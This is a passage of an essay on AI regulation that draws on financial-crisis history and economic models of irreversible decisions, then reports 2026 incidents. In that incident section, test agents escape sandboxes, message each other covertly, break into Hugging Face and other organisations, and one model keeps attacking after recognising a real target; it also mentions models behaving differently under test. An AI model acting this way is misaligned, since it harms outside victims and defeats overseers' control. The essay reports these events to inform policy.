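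### Thin capital and risk outside the banks

Other evidence suggests that banks themselves had not become much safer. SRISK, an estimate of how short of capital financial firms would be in a severe market fall, was higher worldwide than in 2008, according to a February 2020 article on Oxford Law Blogs. SRISK is a sum of money, so the increase partly reflects a larger financial sector. Natasha Sarin and Larry Summers, cited in the same article, found that the reforms had made no material difference to measures of bank risk such as volatility.

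The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig made the best-known case against Basel III in their book *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013). Basel III let a bank fund as little as 3 percent of its total assets with its owners' money. A bank at that minimum becomes insolvent if its assets lose just over 3 percent of their value. Before 2008, the big investment banks could withstand a fall of 2.5 percent. Admati and Hellwig wanted the minimum to be 20 to 30 percent.

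Bankers reply that this would make loans more expensive, because shareholders demand a higher return than lenders do. Admati and Hellwig answer that shareholders demand more largely because the bank's heavy borrowing makes its shares risky, and that they would accept a lower return if it borrowed less. Borrowing would still be cheaper for the bank, but mainly because interest is tax-deductible and lenders expect a rescue, both at public expense. Large banks usually hold more capital than the minimum, so the comparison with 2.5 percent makes them look weaker than they are. The argument about costs is still persuasive, and it implies that governments could have made banks much safer after 2008 at little cost to society.

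Stronger banks also help less if risky lending moves elsewhere. Brunnermeier and Landau report that financial firms other than banks, such as insurers, hedge funds and money market funds, now hold about half of the world's financial assets and have grown twice as fast as banks. Private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies, has reached nearly $2 trillion. These funds have no depositors, so they are less exposed to runs than banks, and in principle their own investors bear the losses. But in the second quarter of 2026, investors asked for $22 billion back, and some funds restricted withdrawals. Supervisors often can't see how much such lenders have borrowed or from whom. Governments have been easing the rules for banks to help them compete, rather than extending bank-like rules to these lenders.

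Reform after financial crises has therefore been better at preventing a repeat in the same institutions than at reducing risk in the system as a whole. That record is tolerable only if we can accept another crisis every few decades.

### Lessons for digital regulation

In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Philipp Paech summarises his working paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on what regulators of AI and digital platforms can learn from finance. Most of his advice is about acting early. Before 2008, regulators had almost no view of a shadow banking sector of some $60 trillion, so he wants governments to require reports from digital firms before they need the information. He also wants regulators to have the power to act on a forecast of harm and to write their emergency plans in advance.

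In discussing emergency plans, Paech contrasts the improvised handling of Lehman Brothers with the more orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank. Silicon Valley Bank's closure did follow a prepared procedure, but two days later the government decided to protect all of the bank's depositors, including those with deposits far above the insurance limit, because it feared more runs. The plan made the failure easier to manage but did not settle in advance who would bear the loss.

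Paech expects digital regulation to be harder than financial regulation. After 2008, supervisors in different countries could at least agree that they wanted stability, but governments disagree about privacy, competition and free expression. He also argues that the financial reforms worked where governments paid for skilled supervisors and good data. They may be less willing to pay before a disaster. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the AI Act's toughest duties for high-risk systems, some of them until 2028. If Coffee's curve, in which rules tighten after a crisis and later loosen, applies to AI, the loosening has begun without a crisis.

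### What made learning possible

Governments could learn from financial crises because they survived them. In 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, but Congress could still hold hearings, pass laws and pay for new agencies.

Financial crises also recurred often enough for governments to learn from them. Romano's sources list three American banking crises after 1927, with none between 1933 and 1984, so a generation of bank regulators could spend their whole careers without seeing one. But Laeven and Valencia's 2026 database lists 164 crises worldwide between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. That has given economists plenty to compare, and a government can learn from another country's crisis without going through it.

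Investigators could establish causes, at least roughly. Bankers testified under oath at Senate hearings from 1932 to 1934, and investigators after 2008 could read the contracts and accounts of failed firms. Economists still argue about what caused the Depression, but Congress could create deposit insurance without settling that argument because it was already clear that people rush to withdraw their money when they expect a bank to close.

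Each crisis partly resembled an earlier one. The runs of 1907 hit trust companies, those of the early 1930s hit ordinary banks, and those of 2008 hit investment banks and money market funds. Emergency lending could help in every case, even though the borrowers changed. Deposit insurance was less adaptable because it did not cover the overnight lenders who pulled their money out in 2008.

The institutions that had to learn from financial crises also survived them. After the Federal Reserve's failure in the early 1930s, Congress could reorganise it in 1935 instead of building a new central bank. In a public speech in 2002, Ben Bernanke, then a Federal Reserve governor, told the economist Milton Friedman that he had been right to blame the Federal Reserve for the Depression, and that it would not repeat the mistake. Bernanke was its chairman when Lehman failed in 2008.

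## Whether AI rules can wait for evidence of harm

The worst AI failures, unlike financial crises, might leave nobody able to investigate them or change the law. A government that takes them seriously has to decide what to do beforehand, when it knows least. It risks permitting a system it can't later withdraw, or holding back one that would have done a great deal of good. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, and their answers depend heavily on how people expect to learn about the danger.

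### The value of keeping an option open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined whether to preserve wild land or develop it. An owner can build this year or next, but nobody can restore the land afterwards. They concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict development somewhat.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument in two periods. Suppose that having buildings on the land in the second period will be worth either 10 or −6, with equal odds, and that wild land is worth 0. An owner who has to decide in advance expects 2 from building. An owner who can wait until the answer is known will build only if it is 10, and so expects 5. The difference of 3 is the option value, and building at once makes sense only if it earns more than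 3 in the first period. In general,

E[max(build, preserve)] ≥ max(E[build], E[preserve])

where E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. On average, choosing after the facts are in can't be worse than choosing before. The result doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights is in the same position as the landowner. If it withholds the weights this year, it can still publish them next year, but once it publishes them, it can't recall the copies that others have downloaded.

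Option value can also count against early regulation. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Pollution may do permanent damage, which favours acting now. But a power station that has bought expensive filters can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which favours waiting. In the basic version of his model, the whole cost of the policy is sunk and the future harm from pollution is uncertain. The government should then wait until the expected harm exceeds the policy's cost by a factor of γ/(γ − 1), where γ gets smaller as uncertainty grows. If γ is 3, the expected harm has to be 1.5 times the cost, and if γ is 2, it has to be twice the cost.

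Uncertainty about AI's risks does not by itself justify either regulating now or waiting. It matters which mistake would be harder to correct. If a government makes AI companies file reports, it can repeal the rule in a year, and the companies will have lost very little money. They would lose a lot if a rule made them abandon half-built data centres, and repealing it would not recover that money.

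### Why the best path might be slow

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

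A sector should adopt the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector, so the left side is the extra output from switching today. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is how soon it tends to arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector will be stuck. The brackets contain the losses from being stuck. The sector permanently loses the old technology's output and suffers damage δ, which exceeds the new technology's output. The discount rate ρ and the growth rates gₙ and gₒ convert these yearly losses into a single sum.

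Adoption should be gradual because μ, the probability that a disaster is coming, falls with each year that passes without one. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 percent and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, μ is about 8 percent, and after 40 years it is about 3 percent. Sectors where the damage would be small can adopt early, and the more dangerous ones should wait until μ is lower.

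They find, surprisingly, that a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent a year is worth 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about $71 today. If it grows by 3.8 percent, it is worth 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.038), or $500, so getting stuck with the faster-growing technology costs about seven times as much. Waiting also gives up relatively little, because most of the benefit from such fast growth lies far in the future. If half of the sectors cannot switch back and damage is one to five times a sector's output, full adoption should take about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

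Acemoglu and Lensman say their conclusions depend on their assumptions, so these figures shouldn't be read as a timetable. The higher growth rate is only just below the discount rate, which makes the future loss enormous. The new technology also starts out no better than the old one, so there is little reason to adopt it early. Under their formula, when growth is faster, the first sectors should switch sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the last ones should switch later. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses and faster growth calls for faster adoption.

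Their case for regulation is stronger. Companies count only the damage they would bear themselves, so they adopt AI too early and sometimes in the wrong order across sectors. Flooding social media with AI-generated falsehoods, for example, could be profitable for the platforms but disastrous for democracy. If the government can't set a separate tax for each sector, it can let the less dangerous sectors adopt AI when they choose and bar the others from using it until a set date.

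### When only use reveals the harm

In that model, people learn whether the technology is dangerous as time passes, regardless of how many use it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover a harm only by using the system. Laboratory researchers might find that a social media algorithm has harmless short-term effects but miss how it changes behaviour once everybody has it. If learning requires use, people learn nothing from a delay, and a government that can still withdraw the technology should often speed up adoption to find the problems sooner.

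A small example shows how much depends on these assumptions. A technology earns 1 in each of two periods if everyone uses it. It has a 0.1 probability of being harmful, and full use for one period reveals whether it is. Future gains count as much as present ones.

| First-period choice | Size of the harm | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy everywhere | 5, and use then stops | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 − 5) | 1.4 |
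| Wait for outside information | None, since nobody uses a harmful system | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 | 0.9 |
| Deploy everywhere | 50, which nobody can undo | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 − 50) | −3.1 |
| Pilot with 5 percent of users | 2.5, or 5 percent of 50 | 0.9 × (0.05 + 1) + 0.1 × (0.05 − 2.5) | 0.70 |

With the smaller harm, deploying at once is better than waiting, because the government gets the first period's gain and can still stop afterwards. If no outside information is coming, deploying is worthwhile up to a one-in-three probability of harm. With only one period, the limit would be one in five. When the probability is between one in five and one in three, the government should deploy despite an expected loss in the first period, because of what it will learn. Gans derives a similar result for a moderately pessimistic planner.

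With the larger harm, deploying everywhere is a very bad bet, and waiting is best if a laboratory can settle the question. If it can't, waiting is worth 0, because the government would also refuse a full release in the second period, which would be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (1 − 50), or −4.0. A pilot is worth 0.70. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments of this kind instead of a pause in AI development.

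But the pilot is worth 0.70 only if it reveals the harm. Suppose the harm appears only when more than half of the population uses the technology. The pilot then earns 0.05 and shows no harm whether or not the technology is safe, so the probability of harm is still 0.1 and a full release is still worth −4.0. A government that understands this will stop and keep its 0.05. One that takes the pilot as proof of safety will go ahead and end up with 0.05 − 4.0, or −3.95. That is worse than deploying everywhere at the start, since the pilot has delayed the benefits without preventing any harm. Some AI harms probably do depend on scale in this way, such as those from trading systems that all sell at once or from a society's dependence on a model that it can no longer safely switch off.

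A small trial may miss even a harm that grows smoothly with use. In Gans's model, the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of people using the system. A 5 percent pilot would miss a real harm 19 times out of 20, and finding no harm would lower the probability of harm only from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent. The pilot would be worth 0.05 − 0.1 × 2.5, or −0.20, because people would bear its risk and learn almost nothing.

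Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow for anything between these extremes. Their tests are guaranteed to produce information only if they have enough users, and smaller tests produce it only some of the time. They recommend that the regulator first decide whether to allow a full release or only a limited test, and after a test decide whether to approve the system or make the developer withdraw it. They prefer this to taxing expected harm, because developers tend to be more optimistic than the public and a regulator can't observe developers' beliefs. They see a real example in the restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, which Anthropic called Project Glasswing.

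Their case for testing disappears, however, if nobody can withdraw the system after the test. The regulator should then allow any system whose expected benefits exceed its expected harm and forbid the rest. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how businesses adopt AI, similarly argues that a trial of any kind preserves an option only if its worst outcome is limited and someone can still make a meaningful choice afterwards. A pilot of a medical chatbot in ten hospitals meets both conditions, but testing whether a system would escape by giving it the means to do so meets neither.

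### The case for acting on evidence

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest argument against drastic early action. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to rebuild their work around a new tool. Society would see many failures along the way and adapt to them. They want governments to prioritise reducing uncertainty about AI and to guard against catastrophe mainly through resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They argue that measures based on the assumption that a superintelligent AI will be hard to control would make things worse if that assumption is wrong.

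Their sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares nonproliferation, which depends on a single chokepoint to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands, with resilience, which spreads defences across society. If a licensing system keeps a dangerous model from 95 percent of attackers, the other 5 percent face no further obstacle. Five separate defences that each stop only half the attackers who reach it would let through 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, and the failure of any one would matter much less than the failure of the licensing system.

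This is a strong argument as long as the defences fail independently. A capable enough AI system might help an attacker get through all five, in which case the calculation would no longer apply. The expectation of slow change also fits hospitals and banks better than criminals, who don't need anyone's approval to adopt a new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience requires governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, which governments have been reluctant to invest in. They add that governments that don't improve may be forced into harsher measures that work less well.

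They also object to extraordinary intervention on principle, for reasons that would matter even if it worked. In the writer Stephen Downes's summary, such intervention restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government.

Rishi Bommasani and nineteen colleagues take a more moderate position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. They want evidence to guide AI policy and policy to produce evidence, for example by making companies more open about their safety work and by protecting outside researchers who test their models. This answers the complaint that companies holding the evidence can delay a government that regulates only on evidence. Somebody still has to judge when there is enough evidence, and *NeurIPS should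 lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a leading role for one of the main AI research conferences.

Another way to act on evidence is to commit in advance to a response if a model reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky described such promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, for instance, its developer would have to make sure that users couldn't easily get that help from it. The evidence comes from testing what the model can do, so nobody has to wait for an attack or agree today on when such a model will arrive. The test result is the outside information that makes waiting worth 0.9 in the example above.

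Such a commitment relies on a test, and models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. A model might also pass the threshold during training, before anyone tests it. And a company can weaken a voluntary commitment when a rival gets ahead, so the trigger would be much more credible if it were set in law. Even so, this seems to be the best version of the case for waiting, because it relies on evidence of ability rather than evidence of harm, and evidence of ability can arrive earlier.

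### The case for acting earlier

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error can't work for disasters that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People normally see what goes wrong, limit the damage and learn from it, but after such a disaster nobody could use the lesson. People would have to foresee new kinds of threat and be willing to pay for prevention before any had occurred. Bostrom's advice to governments rests on the same fact that the survival term expresses in Leigh's formula.

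The argument is logically hard to fault, but it covers only errors no one could recover from, so it doesn't rule out learning from smaller errors first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to answer this objection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can experiment freely on AI systems that are too weak to overpower humanity, but that the methods have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't retrieve after launch. Engineers have lost probes that way even though they understood the physics far better than anyone understands a modern AI model. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to stop the development of more capable AI worldwide.

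Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about having one attempt still applies if AI improves gradually. The usual reply is that each model is only a little stronger than one people already know how to handle, but some model would still be the first that could succeed if it tried to take control. Its earlier good behaviour might have depended on having no such chance. This doesn't prove that a strong system would misbehave, and Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident that it would than this argument alone justifies. But the argument matters even if the probability of misbehaviour is modest, as the figure of −3.1 illustrates.

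Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell value evidence, but in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) they argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Familiar, measurable harms are easier for researchers to document, and companies control much of the information about their own systems. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. The paper argues that the first AI rules should help uncover risks, and it lists 15 goals for such rules.

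They largely agree with Bommasani and his colleagues on those first steps, since both groups want companies to disclose more and outsiders to be able to check what they disclose. A government could adopt most of these measures without deciding who is right about the risk of catastrophe. The two groups disagree over proposals to stop a company from building or releasing a model while the evidence is still limited.

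### Whether small failures come first

Much of the dispute turns on whether a dangerous technology gives a warning. Return to the harm of 50, and suppose that a harmful system first causes a trivial failure, in time for people to stop it, with probability w. They keep the first period's gain of 1 and avoid the disaster. Deploying everywhere at once is then worth

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × [w × 1 + (1 − w) × (1 − 50)] = −3.1 + 5w

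The expected value of deploying is above zero if w, the probability of a warning, is more than 0.62, and it is higher than that of waiting for outside information if w is more than 0.80. So someone who thinks a warning is 90% likely should deploy, and someone who thinks it is 50% likely should not, even though they agree about everything else.

A warning also helps only if people recognise it and act in time. If a small failure comes first in 90 percent of cases, investigators recognise what it means in 80 percent of those, and officials act in time in 80 percent of those, then w, the chance of a warning that leads to timely action, is only about 0.58. American regulators ignored warnings before 2008, and that record gives no reason to assume higher figures.

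Warnings, like Weil's near misses, are more likely with misuse of AI than with loss of control. Cyberattacks, for example, range from minor to severe. But if an AI system waits to act until it can succeed, nobody can estimate w for it from a record of clumsy failures.

Small failures also have to resemble the large one, or people will fix the wrong thing. The bank runs of 1907 and 2008 were alike enough for emergency lending to help in both. A chatbot that invents a refund policy and a model that helps design a pathogen have much less in common. Better fact-checking would fix the chatbot but might make the other model more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect more resemblance, since they think most AI disasters would involve familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software. That is plausible for attacks by people, and is a reason to repair those weaknesses now.

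Learning from use has also worked when the harm was large but gradual. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives the example of the chemist Thomas Midgley, who developed both leaded petrol and the refrigerant freon. Leaded petrol caused lead pollution, and freon helped to thin the ozone layer. Governments eventually forced a switch to other products and encouraged research that improved them. Gans concludes that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than banning a technology beforehand. This approach suits harms that build up slowly and that a company can afford to pay for. It suits an engineered epidemic poorly, because the harm would come quickly and exceed what a company could pay. Gans also describes how an industry can get locked into one technology. Civilian nuclear power settled on light-water reactors largely because submarines had used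 them, and by the time people worried about the reactors' safety, the alternatives were far behind.

### What precaution can destroy

Delaying AI can lead to deaths, though supporters of early action sometimes write as if it cost only money. Suppose AI research would produce a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year, and a rule delays it by two years. The 200,000 deaths in the meantime would be as permanent as any others. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 40,000. Someone who puts the danger at several percent and thinks two more years would help could easily expect a reduction that large. If AI could instead prevent 10 million deaths a year, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Many people who take the danger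 seriously would doubt that a two-year delay could lower it that much, particularly if developers in other countries carried on.

Precaution could also entrench power. A government that allows only two or three companies to build advanced AI gives them, and itself, an advantage that later voters may find hard to take away. If the permitted systems become very capable, that advantage might be permanent. Leaving developers alone carries the same danger, because one of them might get far enough ahead to hold the same power without a licence. Since either policy might end in something irreversible, "better safe than sorry" is not enough reason to choose one over the other.

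Pindyck's distinction is more useful here, because governments can reverse some precautions more easily than others. They can drop a reporting duty or a security standard for model weights if the danger fades, and delaying the publication of weights by a few months loses only those months. These measures are worth taking on weak evidence. A worldwide halt enforced by treaty, or a permanent monopoly, would need much stronger evidence, or at least an expiry date and a way for those it disadvantages to challenge it.

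A temporary pause is a middle option, and its value depends on when it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pauses of equal length in a model where developers use the time for safety research. Under some conditions, a later pause leaves total risk lower than an immediate pause or no pause would. This could happen if researchers learn more from studying capable AI systems than weak ones. But waiting also delays the extra research, and risk may exceed a set ceiling before the pause starts. A government that plans to pause later therefore needs a trigger it can detect in time and the power to stop developers when it does.

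## How governments reacted to the AI incidents of 2026

Before the summer of 2026, people who argued about whether governments should wait for evidence of harm before acting on AI relied mostly on hypothetical cases. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' computers. The incidents were the first real test of reactive governance in AI, because the damage was small and mostly repairable and governments could still act on the warning.

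### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well agents running on several models could hack software. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, as it explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Many of the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. During training in May and June, some found ways to get online and leave messages for one another. An internal team noticed part of this in late May, but the people who handled the later security problem didn't realise how much it mattered. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared system. Security staff repaired it, OpenAI resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

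Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. Most of the agents already had the correct answers but wrongly believed these would not be enough to pass, so the attack did not improve their scores.

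Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible. Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led staff to start shutting down the tests. The next day, about a week after the breach (Fortune, 2026), they connected the activity to Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI told the public. OpenAI (2026) also reported that the agents had used a few accounts on other services. It deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible, which it had never meant to release.

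OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report, the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts by 13 May and apparently used them to probe the site for weaknesses. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the independent researcher who found this activity, thinks catching it at the time could have prevented the July breach. Neither he nor OpenAI found evidence that it was part of the later attack, but OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. Two people familiar with another case said OpenAI's staff learned that their agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, only after an outside safety group found the activity.

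Small failures came before the larger one, as people who are optimistic about getting warnings would expect. People inside the company saw some of these failures but did not understand what they meant.

### What Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations, three in total. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and the reviewers had found all three incidents by the next day.

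Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the test systems connected. In the most serious incident, a model obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers. The hosting site automatically removed it after about an hour. In the third, an experimental model broke into a company's application, worked out that the company was real, and stopped. The oldest of the three models had reached the same conclusion about its own target but carried on. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of its testing arrangements than of the models, which seems fair for the experimental model but too generous for the oldest one.

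Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The incidents were also rare enough that a smaller review could have missed them. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had about a 12 percent chance of including any of the six.

When a bank fails, its customers soon notice that they can't get their money. In the AI incidents of 2026, much of the evidence came from records that the developers held and chose to search. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse its incident, but Fortune reported that OpenAI limited their analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July. To react to AI failures, governments will therefore need a way to learn of them that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

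### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The US government took its first step on 2 June, before anyone had disclosed these incidents, when President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to design a voluntary system for examining powerful models before release. The system would let developers give the government access up to 30 days before releasing a model more widely, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14, as the lobbying firm BGR explained in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

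The order covers models with advanced hacking abilities. It explicitly forbids anyone to interpret it as a licensing requirement (The Washington Times, 2026). However, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, suggested in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the voluntary system could become the foundation for stronger federal oversight.

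OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies accepted the resulting framework at a White House meeting in early August. Fortune (2026) reported that the government did not plan to publish it, so outsiders could not see which models it covered or where it set the thresholds. A review before release would have missed the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

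The plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA, the brokers' industry body, was also reported before the disclosures, on 17 July, four days before OpenAI's announcement. PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) linked the plan to complaints about recent government curbs on new models, including the June order that took Claude Fable 5 offline. The early pressure for a regulator therefore came more from the government's improvised handling of AI companies than from any publicly known harm.

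On 23 July, after the disclosures, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a regulator. Officials circulated a draft executive order to create it, but in August The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the effort had stalled.

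On 29 September the White House announced an agreement with the industry, the Accord on Super Intelligence, along with another executive order. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and lets companies keep their safety audit results private, according to *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (PYMNTS, 2026). Nextgov also ran a headline that month saying OpenAI agents had accessed Census Bureau and SEC data and tried to hack the Department of Education's website.

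The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. It could do so because it already had legal authority over those banks. That authority protects some of the likely victims, but it does not stop an AI agent from escaping.

### Investigations under existing law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also relied on existing powers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices,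 which it could use against a company that misled people about its precautions. However, the ban sets no specific standard for isolating a dangerous model during a test.

A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed another suit on 16 November (Farrell 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*). Bonta compares OpenAI's conduct to a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers the community. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and pay penalties based on what it earned from the riskiest parts of its business. OpenAI replies that Bonta has singled it out for problems that other developers share.

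The California case partly resembles Weil's proposal for near misses, because the harm to Hugging Face was modest and the state is asking for a penalty that doesn't depend on the size of the harm. If the court agrees, developers would have a financial reason to prevent small escapes as well as disasters. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, so the state could win without the court deciding how much a developer should pay for risk alone.

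The European Commission has had the most specific powers since 2 August, when it gained authority to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can investigate developers and fine them up to 3 percent of their yearly sales. In October its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

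The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during internal tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act covers a model that escapes during its developer's tests, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about how far the act reaches. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Two days later, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quoted a spokesperson who said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers.

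### How a FINRA for AI would work

FINRA is a private body, supervised by the SEC, that nearly all American securities brokers must join. It writes rules, examines its members and punishes violations. Congress has created similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas proposed one for AI in April 2026, and by July the idea had powerful supporters. Google published a plan with this structure, while Anthropic and OpenAI published their own federal frameworks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted an AI standards body working before the end of the year. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop the plan that reached the White House.

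AI developers already coordinate on risk through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes every major frontier developer except xAI. According to an article in Lawfare, the forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Thomas's design would provide all three.

Membership would be compulsory for any organisation with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Only a handful of models currently reach this threshold. A government supervisor would update it, rather than the members, who might set it to burden their competitors. The supervisor could also add a company that had obviously structured itself to avoid membership. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

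The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. Members would elect the industry governors as a group, so that no company could claim a seat. A new independent governor would need a majority of the independent governors and a majority of the industry governors. On a board the size of FINRA's, which now has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, filling one vacant independent seat would take 6 votes from the 11 remaining independents and 6 from the industry governors. The supervisor could veto the choice, but only the board could remove someone already serving. Thomas cares about this protection because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent federal agencies at will.

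The supervisor would have to approve every rule. It could also ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write one itself if the industry body's response was inadequate. Thomas expects developers to prefer writing the rules themselves, so this threat should keep them writing rules after they have met the minimum requirements. Bessent's plan would reportedly make the SEC the supervisor. The SEC has long experience with industry bodies of this kind but lacks the expertise to test models for biological or cyber dangers. Thomas would instead build a supervisor around the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already evaluates models.

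Examiners would audit members' work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before its developer deployed it, even for internal use. A developer could appeal a finding to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The industry body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions of released models.

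The body would have to pay about $1 million a year each to hire good engineers. Thomas would fund it through a charge on companies that provide computing power, which would also cover foreign and open-weight models running in the United States. For example, a 0.1 percent charge on $500 billion of computing would raise $500 million, enough for 500 engineers if all of it went to their pay.

The requirement to test internal models would fill a gap in the June order. But OpenAI's agents broke out during testing, so requiring more tests would not have stopped them and could have created more chances to escape. The most useful early rules would set a security standard for dangerous tests and require developers to report any escape within days. Thomas's examiners could enforce both rules, although his proposal doesn't specify them.

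### Too little government, or too much

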